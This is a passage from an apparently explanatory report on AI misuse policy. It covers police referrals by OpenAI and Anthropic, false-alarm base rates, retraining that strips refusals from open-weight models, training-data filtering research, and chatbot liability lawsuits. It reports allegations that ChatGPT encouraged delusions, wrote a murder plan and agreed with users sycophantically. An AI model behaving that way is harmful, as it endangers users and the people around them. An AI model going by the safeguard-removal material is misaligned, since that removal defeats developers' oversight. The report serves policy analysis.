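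OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the current process, which has four steps:

1. Classifiers and other software scan conversations and account activity for signs of harm.
2. A trained reviewer reads what the software has flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass it on for further investigation.
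3. In the most serious cases, investigators assess the overall risk against a structured set of criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If OpenAI finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police.

Banned users can appeal. OpenAI discloses most bans for violence only to the user, as it did with Van Rootselaar's. OpenAI has said that it does not report people who may harm only themselves, to respect their privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

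Reviewers often need information from outside the conversation to judge a threat. Sean Zadig, the head of information security at Yahoo, told the New York Times that researching a threat involves finding out where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they seem able to carry it out. An AI company may know little of this, but the police can check criminal records or visit the user.

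OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the police in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many reports led to arrests. The number is tiny compared with the service's hundreds of millions of users and the 126,597 reports OpenAI made about child sexual exploitation in the first half of the year.

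US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, while reports about planned violence are mostly voluntary. Planned violence is also harder to identify, because software can recognise a known abuse image by its hash but can't use a database to determine which angry users mean what they write.

Police also ask OpenAI for records, usually about people they are already investigating. Figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and the company's report for the previous half-year show that these requests have increased sharply.

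| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

Non-content requests are for details such as a user's name, email address and payments. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for the user's conversations. Emergency requests concern an immediate danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65 per cent of the non-content requests, 83 per cent of the content requests and only one of the ten emergency requests.

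The increase suggests that chat records are becoming a normal part of police work, which matters for accountability even when nobody reads the records in time to prevent a crime. It doesn't show that more people are using ChatGPT to commit crimes, because more people may be using it for everything, and detectives may have learned that its records are worth requesting.

### Why most alarms are false

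As with the biology classifiers, most alarms about planned violence will be false, because real planners are so rare. Suppose a service has one billion users, of whom 100 are really planning an attack. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of everyone else. The result is

100 × 0.99 = 99 true alarms

999,999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 100,000 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. If the company sent every alarm to the police, officers would question roughly a thousand harmless people for each person actually planning violence.

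Human reviewers therefore have to remove nearly all the false alarms without losing the true ones. Reading 100,099 alarms at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for around ten people, which is manageable. Judging them accurately is much harder. If the reviewers recognised 90 per cent of the real planners and wrongly reported only 1 per cent of the harmless users, they would report 89 planners and about 1,000 harmless people, so 92 per cent of their reports would be wrong.

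A stricter threshold makes each report more likely to be correct, but more attackers go unreported. If reviewers reported only one in 2,000 harmless users, they would report about 50 of them. If the stricter threshold also meant they recognised only half of the planners, they would report about 50 of those too. Half of the reports would then be correct, but half of the planners would go unreported. According to OpenAI, the software flagged Van Rootselaar, but she went unreported because her case did not meet the threshold.

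Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told the New York Times that a search for how to make a bomb is "extremely cryptic", while a chat shows much more of what a person is thinking. But some alarming conversations come from people writing fiction or indulging a fantasy, and others from researchers who invent threats to see how chatbots respond.

Reviewers can also mistakenly restore a dangerous user's account. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that it deactivated a man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team restored it the next day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that, according to the complaint, the account included chats naming people he was targeting. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly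 weapon.

### Arrests after reports to the police

OpenAI says its reports are helping to disrupt violent plots. One of the two news stories it has cited as evidence concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Investigators accuse him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Correio Braziliense (2026) reports that he wanted to avoid paying child support. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

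The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A court would need both sides of the conversation to tell whether he was pursuing a plan or following the chatbot's suggestions.

OpenAI's own interests may influence what it hands over. Marple argues that the company is reluctant to volunteer evidence that reflects badly on its product, and ChatGPT's replies could show that it encouraged a user or gave useful advice.

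Anthropic also reports users to the police. On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told its chatbot, Claude, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic's software flagged the messages and a human team then informed the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. By 30 September she faced a felony charge under a state law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November.

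She later said she uses AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff. A court may have to consider whether typing a threat to a chatbot counts as making one if the person doesn't expect anyone else to read it. The arrest may have prevented a shooting or punished someone for venting. The technology site Tom's Hardware counted her conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

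An earlier report to police by Anthropic ended without charges. In 2025 the company told them that a user had bought a rifle and had its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that Anthropic did not give the police transcripts, so they could not judge the threat independently. The user later said it had been a joke. Anthropic was both the potential victim and the only party that had seen the evidence, which is a good reason for companies to give police the full conversation whenever they report someone.

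### Privacy and the case for reporting

The basic objection to this kind of monitoring is that software scans the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people to find a handful who are dangerous. Many users tell a chatbot things they would tell no one else. OpenAI has acknowledged that a police interrogation can be very distressing for someone who has done nothing wrong.

To protect themselves, companies may also report too many users. The law professor Eric Goldman told the San Francisco Standard that AI companies face significant liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. He argues that as the companies become more unpopular, they come under more pressure to report people who should not be targets. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits add to that pressure, since a company can be sued for not reporting a user.

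The main argument for reporting such conversations is that confidentiality should not protect a credible plan to kill someone. US privacy law generally stops technology companies from revealing users' conversations, but it makes an exception for emergencies involving a threat of death or serious injury. OpenAI alerted the FBI to a Florida man who had repeatedly entered detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend, and police arrested him, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). His ex-girlfriend had a strong claim to a warning, even though nobody can prove that he would have carried out the plan.

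This justifies reporting serious threats after careful review, but not reporting every disturbing conversation. The worry that people will stop confiding in chatbots also remains. After the arrest over the Claude messages, the Lee County sheriff warned that AI users are "never truly anonymous". Such publicity may deter idle threats, but it may also silence people who would have benefited from talking about violent thoughts, and careful planners learn from it to keep quiet. Wilkins (2026) points out in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a determined planner can also move to another chatbot.

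Marple wants the police, not company employees, to decide which threats are credible. He proposes that lawmakers require chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks must for transactions that may be linked to crime. This would take the decision away from executives with a reputation to protect.

Zadig thinks it could backfire in the United States, because if the law forced companies to search for crimes, courts might treat them as agents of the government and their searches as unconstitutional. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that more reports could overwhelm the police, who can do little with a report that is not "timely, relevant and actionable". The base rates support his concern, since a duty to report every suspicious conversation would send the police most of the 100,000 false alarms in the example. They would be far less burdened if companies had to report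 only the cases that survive careful review.

### New restrictions after the attack

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced further measures in a post titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. Several of them restrict what ChatGPT will do instead of relying on reviewers to identify dangerous users. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes the changes, which OpenAI said would begin to take effect within weeks.

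ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even when the information is available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker obtained the weapons or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. People can still ask how an attack affected the victims and what warning signs to look for. The limits apply to all users, including historians and crime reporters, whatever their age or reason for asking.

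Users OpenAI believes are under 18 will also lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse. Chen (2026) notes in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that this applies even when a question "appears harmless". A teenager who hunts with their family may therefore get less help, though they can still ask how to prevent violence or find support. OpenAI estimates age from behaviour and other signals, and adults it misclassifies can confirm their age through an outside company. Van Rootselaar was 18 at the time of the attack, so these limits would not have applied to her by then unless the software had misjudged her age.

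According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will share less information that could be misused. It will also be able to end a conversation automatically if the user fixates on violence or on seriously harming someone. If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Since July, the company has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it plans to tell them about pauses too.

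These measures harm a wrongly flagged user far less than a police visit would, so OpenAI can apply them at a lower threshold. In the example, ending 100,000 harmless conversations would annoy people, but reporting all of those conversations to the police would be intolerable. Parents can also respond to a warning that is too weak for the police to act on. The restrictions on information will probably prevent less, because someone planning an attack can find most accounts of past attacks with an ordinary search. If ending a chat makes a person stop talking to ChatGPT, reviewers get no further evidence of what that person intends.

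OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. Rijo notes that the company has not promised to include the number of bans or the number of reports to police in each country. To judge whether the system works, outsiders would also need to know how many reports led police to someone with a weapon or a real plan, how many led them to someone harmless, and how many banned users came back.

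## Models that anyone can download

OpenAI could ban Van Rootselaar, and could have reported her, because every ChatGPT message passes through the company's computers. People who download an open-weight model can run it on computers its developer doesn't control, so the developer cannot filter or log their conversations, ban them or report them to the police.

### Why both strategies weaken at once

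A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the files can retrain it to stop refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing protections fail after at most several hundred steps of retraining. According to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China, stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Other people can then copy the altered model without repeating the work.

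If testers find a weakness in a hosted model's safeguards, the provider can fix it for all users that week. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the safeguards of two leading Chinese models barely hindered its tests.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people run them on another company's computers. This leaves some control, because that company can filter and log their use if it wants to. But the hardware obstacle doesn't last long. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year earlier or less, according to its page *Open-weight models*.

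### How much time a restriction buys

When a company filters or withholds a hosted model, determined users have to wait until an open-weight model can do the same things. AISI calls the lag between the two models "preparation time" for defenders. Estimates from 2026 range from four to seven months.

| Source | What it compared | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Separate hacking tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 months |
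| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Mid-2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, combined score | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |

How far open models appear to trail closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case the longer figures are more accurate.

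Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, which makes it a useful check on these averages. In September, an American AI developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) about as well as Mythos. The restriction had delayed wide access to that particular skill by about five months. The developer may compete with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

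The gap partly depends on how well companies guard their hosted models. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and reproduce the models' abilities. If so, better identity checks could lengthen the gap as well as keep out hackers.

Suppose a new hacking ability takes eight months to reach open-weight models. Defenders with early access to the hosted model could use the time as follows:

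1. In the first two months, software makers run the model on their own products and rank the flaws it finds.
2. In the third and fourth months, they write and test the fixes.
3. From the fifth month to the seventh, banks, hospitals and other customers install the fixes and replace equipment too old to receive them.
4. In the last month, they use the model to attack their own networks and find what they missed.

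With a gap of four months, attackers would get an equivalent model just as customers began installing the fixes. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so customers who hadn't yet installed it would be at greater risk. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Where open-weight models already have this ability, customers need to install fixes within days.

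Eight months is also a short time for large organisations. South Korean regulators began discussing in June 2026 whether to relax rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks could use outside AI for defence. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the regulators were still considering it in October, after an attacker using AI had broken into several banks. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that by 8 October they had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed.

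A restriction keeps some of its value after the gap closes, because running a downloaded model takes more effort than opening an app, and some people won't bother, as with booters.

### Have offenders moved to downloaded models?

The cases from 2025 and 2026 do not show the same person being blocked by a hosted model and later using a downloaded one, though people often assume that criminals make this switch. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on the accounts Anthropic had banned, warns that more sophisticated attackers "may" use open-source models to avoid monitoring. That is plausible, given that OxyContin users turned to close substitutes.

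The South Korean attacks affected 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records. The security company CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to run a Chinese tool that tests networks for weaknesses. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, through Claude Code. DeepSeek and Zhipu release models for download, so the case shows that criminals can do serious damage with models from open-weight developers. But DeepSeek also sells access to models that run on its own computers, and Lee does not report that the attacker downloaded any model or that another provider had refused to help.

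Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the working files of another attacker, who used DeepSeek for the attack and Claude Code only to test connections. Unit 42 thinks the attacker was probably still comparing AI products. A refusal or the price might have influenced the choice. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although Opus got further.

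Many offenders still use hosted models. By August 2026, Anthropic had disrupted misuse ranging from hacking and fraud to surveillance and weapons development. Hackers who can use stolen accounts to move between hosted services have less reason to run a model themselves.

The best evidence that monitoring affects offenders' choice of tools comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source models as the "tool of choice" for offenders who make such images with AI. IWF analysts saw offenders on dark web forums advise each other against hosted tools such as Grok Imagine, because the provider might keep records and trace users. Some forums banned members who tried these tools.

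These offenders evidently take logging seriously enough to avoid it, so it seems to have deterred them from using a hosted model but not from making the images. This doesn't show that they switched from hosted models, since many may have used downloaded ones from the start. Less careful offenders did use Grok, and police arrested some of them.

The IWF found 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. It also says that the total depends on where IWF analysts look and what the public reports, so the true increase could be smaller or larger. New tools could have produced this rise even if nobody had switched to them from a hosted service.

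### Filtering the training data

Retraining can remove a refusal because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tested whether a model that had never learned the knowledge would be harder to misuse. They used harmless information about biology that tends to accompany knowledge of biological weapons.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of words typical of the unwanted material, and passed the roughly 92 per cent that contained fewer than two of them. A small classifier read the rest and removed those that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the first stage had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of those in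 the main training stage.

They then trained several models from scratch, using the same design and amount of text but filtering the text differently. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), which is small by current standards.

The standard test of biology knowledge offers four answers to each question, and a model that knows no biology can score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

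Next, they tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, using about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as the safeguards that developers add after training had withstood. Even retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text undid one of those safeguards, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

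O'Brien and colleagues admit 10,000 steps isn't many, since anyone able to retrain a model could continue for longer at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to get. Their harmless dataset came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous data would probably take more expertise to assemble. This obstacle would be more likely to stop a novice than a government laboratory.

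Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information, for example by letting the model search the internet. A second safeguard made the models worse at using such information, but nothing the researchers tried held up when the models were both retrained and given the information. Someone who already has a document containing the information may need the model less, although the model could still explain it.

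Filtering training data seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies. When other researchers removed offensive text from training data, their models did not reliably become harder to misuse. Hacking knowledge would probably be difficult to filter out, because much of it is also needed to write and repair software. Sexual images are also a poor candidate for filtering, because offenders can adapt an image model to produce them with little data or skill.

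Filtering therefore looks most useful in biology, where the knowledge is specialised and the possible harm is greatest. It could also make tiered access more precise. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could leave sensitive knowledge out of the model and let trusted users look it up in a separate database. But for filtering to work, every leading developer of open-weight models would have to do it, because users could otherwise choose a model whose developer had not.

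### Staged release, distribution and policing

A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service before releasing the files. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 this way, with the files due at the end of July 2026. The delay lets outsiders test the model while the developer can still cancel the release, but it helps only if someone does the testing and the developer is willing to cancel. AISI planned to compare Kimi K3 with the other open-weight models only after the files were released, when anyone could already have copied them.

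Governments are deciding who may test AI models. In Britain, a company that checks whether its image model can produce child abuse images risks committing a crime if the model does produce them. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* describes a government proposal to protect approved testers from prosecution. In the United States, the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk cover only closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This leaves out open models, whose developers have the least chance to correct a mistake after release.

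Websites that distribute models are another place to act. They can refuse to carry a model built for abuse, much as app stores remove nudify apps. When the IWF published its report in early 2026, lawmakers were considering several duties that could reach distributors:

- a British bill would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI model designed to produce child abuse images;
- the European Union was negotiating similar offences, including distributing such a model;
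- a US bill would increase the liability of companies that host or promote child abuse material, though no federal law explicitly banned the models themselves.

These laws target models made for abuse, so they burden hardly any legitimate users. A broader law could require sites to see safety test results before offering a powerful general model, or to check who downloads it. That would slow down students and small companies as well as criminals, and copies would soon appear elsewhere.

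Even the narrow duties will miss many models. In December 2025 IWF analysts found 202 specialised models on a single dark web forum, some trained to imitate identified victims. Offenders also share models through encrypted networks that no site controls. Banning these models from mainstream sites would mostly stop people who don't know where else to look, which could still be worthwhile if many users are as casual as booter customers.

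The police can still investigate what people do with a model, because a hacker has to enter someone's network and a person who shares an abuse image has to send it somewhere. Image files sometimes record which model made them, although offenders can remove this information. Private use is much harder to detect. It may also be harder to punish in the United States, where a district court ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made abuse images.

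In the South Korean case, police identified 28 internet addresses, most of which the attacker had used to hide. CrowdStrike found a better clue in a Claude Code session, where the attacker had asked for help writing a CV and given an age, a university and a city in China. But the attacker had first entered a different date of birth, and nobody had confirmed that the details were real. An offender who runs everything on their own computer leaves fewer clues like this, unless the police seize the computer.

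### The case for openness

Open-weight models let a hospital or law firm use AI without sending confidential records to another company. Users can adapt a model to their own work, and no provider can change or withdraw it once they rely on it. Safety researchers need the weights too. AISI, which warns about the risks, uses open-weight models in some of its work, and O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study the effects of filtering.

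Downloadable models can also help defenders, some of whose requests hosted models often refuse. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox result supports Papadatos, because the attacks were ready before users could get the fixes.

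Defenders of openness also argue that regulators should judge a model by what it adds to the tools people already have:

added risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it.

Blocking a new model prevents very little misuse if a search engine gives the same instructions or an older downloadable model performs just as well. For this reason, the laboratory trial with novices compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet.

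This is the right comparison for a single release. It supports publishing most models, but not the first open-weight model with a dangerous new ability. GLM-5.3 probably adds little for someone writing a fraudulent email, but no earlier free model was as good at building exploits. The answer also depends on how well companies protect their hosted models, since a downloadable model adds more when users can't get the same help elsewhere.

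Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If ten successive releases each raised the number of attacks by 5 per cent, attacks would rise by 63 per cent in total (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A regulator who compared each model only with the one before might approve all ten. A regulator who compared the latest model with the tools of a few years earlier would see the total increase, but by then nobody could withdraw the earlier releases.

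Restricting open-weight models is becoming more expensive as more companies use them. The two House committees examined three American companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees found that the companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committees warn that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

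Their main worry is dependence on China, which is partly separate from misuse. They want the United States to build its own open-weight alternative. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would encourage companies to adopt American models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American models would give businesses a supplier they trust more, but criminals could download those models and remove their refusals too. Preventing misuse would still require the American developers to filter their training data or hold back their most dangerous models.

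## Making developers pay: liability for what users do

Filtering training data or holding back a dangerous model costs a developer money, while the harm from misuse falls mostly on other people. Liability is a form of accountability, but because it makes the developer pay for some of that harm, it can also lead a company to restrict its product before anyone is harmed.

### Liability compared with regulation

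In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. A regulator sets rules in advance, such as a requirement to test a product before selling it. Liability leaves the precautions to the people running the activity and makes them pay if they cause harm. Shavell identified four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

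Liability has an advantage over regulation when private parties understand a risk better than the government does. A user planning a crime knows what they intend, which no regulator can see. The developer knows the model, its safeguards and what other users have tried. But a developer has no experience of a biological attack, and governments may have secret intelligence about who is planning one.

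Few users could pay for a serious harm. A hacker with $50,000 in savings who causes $100 million in damage would pay no more for causing $200 million. A large developer could pay for most harms short of an epidemic.

Users also escape lawsuits easily, because they can use stolen accounts or live in a country whose courts won't help. A developer with an office and a bank account is much easier to sue, provided the victim can show which company's model the offender used. Victims of nudify websites often can't show this, and someone who runs an open-weight model may leave no record of using it.

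Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, since courts deal only with the cases where something went wrong, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies too. Suing one developer is also cheaper than finding and suing a thousand users.

The developer is therefore usually the more useful defendant, but the incentive is still weaker than the harm would justify. Ignoring legal fees and punitive damages, a defendant expects to pay

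chance of a successful claim × the smaller of the harm and the defendant's assets.

With invented figures for a harm of $100 million, this gives:

| Defendant | Assets | Chance of a successful claim | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | $50,000 | 10% | $5,000 |
| Small developer | $20 million | 30% | $6 million |
| Large developer | $10 billion | 30% | $30 million |

An expected bill of $30 million would pay for a lot of safeguards, but it is less than a third of the harm.

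Shavell addressed this gap in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984). Regulators make mistakes because they know too little, and liability is too weak when injurers can't pay or nobody sues them, so using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. Some American states have started combining the two. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with civil penalties for those that don't. Victims can still sue over the harm.

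### Who pays for a stolen card

Payment cards are an older example of making a company pay for crimes that other people commit with its product. In 1970 the US Congress capped a credit card holder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. Banks had to absorb the rest or pass it on to shops under the card networks' rules. Banks could rarely recover the money from the thief, so they had a strong reason to prevent fraud. By the 1990s they were using software that learned each customer's spending habits and flagged purchases that didn't fit, much as AI companies now use classifiers.

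Countries differed on who had the burden of proof when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, which allows a rough comparison. American banks had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to show that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, reports that banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

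This is useful evidence that a company takes more care when it bears the loss, but it covers only a few countries, whose banking systems also differed in other ways. The American rule also did not always produce the best security. Britain had largely switched to cards with chips by 2006, but the big American card networks waited until October 2015 to shift the cost of counterfeit fraud onto whichever bank or shop had not adopted chips. Replacing millions of cards and terminals was expensive, and a company that pays for fraud will tolerate it if prevention costs more. In Britain, chips made cards harder to counterfeit, and criminals turned to fraudulent purchases by phone and online.

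Card fraud also suits this kind of liability unusually well. The customer sees the false charge on a statement, the amount is exact, and the bank has a record of it. AI-assisted fraud sometimes comes close. A shooting doesn't, because nobody can say how much a chatbot contributed or put an uncontroversial price on the deaths. Banks also earn money from honest purchases, so they have a reason not to block too many. An AI company, by contrast, loses little when it refuses one question from a subscriber who will probably keep paying.

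### Character.AI and OpenAI in court

Most of the leading American lawsuits involve users who harmed themselves rather than attacked someone else. They matter for misuse because courts may use them to decide whether a chatbot is legally a product and what its developer owes to the people it hurts. A product has a design defect if it is unreasonably dangerous even when it works as intended. Failure to warn means the maker didn't tell people about a danger it knew or should have known about. Under strict liability, a victim can win without proving the company was careless.

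Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide because of his intimate conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue against the company, its founders and Google, and treated the app as a product. Wisner Baum, a plaintiffs' law firm, notes that this was a procedural ruling, not a finding of liability. The judge also declined, at that stage, to accept Character.AI's argument that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

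The case never reached a jury. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability. The settlements may have compensated the families, but other developers have no verdict from which to learn which safeguards would have been enough.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. OpenAI responded that November that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. If courts accept that defence, a company could reduce its liability by forbidding dangerous uses in terms that few people read. Otherwise, developers will have to plan for users who ignore the rules, as manufacturers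 already do for many foreseeable uses of their products.

The courts have made little progress on these questions. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI in California. The cases were to remain on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Raine case is one of those listed in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate testing and that its tendency to agree with users reinforced delusions, according to the National Law Review. As of 1 December 2026, the families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

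State governments can sue when individuals lack the money or evidence to do so. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. The states shared lawyers and much of the text of their lawsuits, which makes suing much cheaper for each of them.

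### When the user commits a crime

A developer has a stronger defence when a user deliberately harms someone else. American courts often treat a later crime as an intervening cause that ends the responsibility of anyone who acted earlier. The main exception is a crime that the earlier party should have foreseen. A locksmith is not usually liable for a burglary by a former student, but might be if the student had told the locksmith which house he planned to burgle.

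OpenAI uses this reasoning to defend itself in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

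Logs weaken the claim that a crime was unforeseeable. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to an account that OpenAI had flagged and banned, which is much better evidence of foresight than a conversation nobody had noticed. This gives companies a reason to monitor users less carefully, because monitoring produces evidence against them. Courts could weaken that incentive by treating a failure to monitor as careless too.

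In other cases, plaintiffs blame the chatbot for the user's wish to do harm. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband, then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. If that is true, the product helped to cause the crime, so the crime did not simply interrupt the chain of events. In April 2026 a federal judge let another case, over a murder-suicide, continue alongside a similar one in state court. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that the judge doubted the state case would resolve all the issues, so the order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

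### American and European law

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally stops people from suing an online service over content that someone else provided. For example, it protects a social network when a user posts a defamatory message. The law is harder to apply to a chatbot's answer, because the company's own model wrote it. Two of the law's sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said they don't believe it covers such answers. A company could still argue that the user supplied the harmful content, for example when a chatbot only translates a threat. This distinction is especially hard to draw for the images that Grok made and posted on X.

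Members of Congress have proposed very different rules. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would give victims a clearer route to compensation by classifying AI systems as products and letting people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developer publishes information about how the model works and where it fails. This would give developers more certainty and shift responsibility to the professionals, who have the training to check the model's answers.

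Europe has already chosen a stricter rule. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and a victim does not have to prove that the company was careless. Three of its provisions are particularly relevant to misuse:

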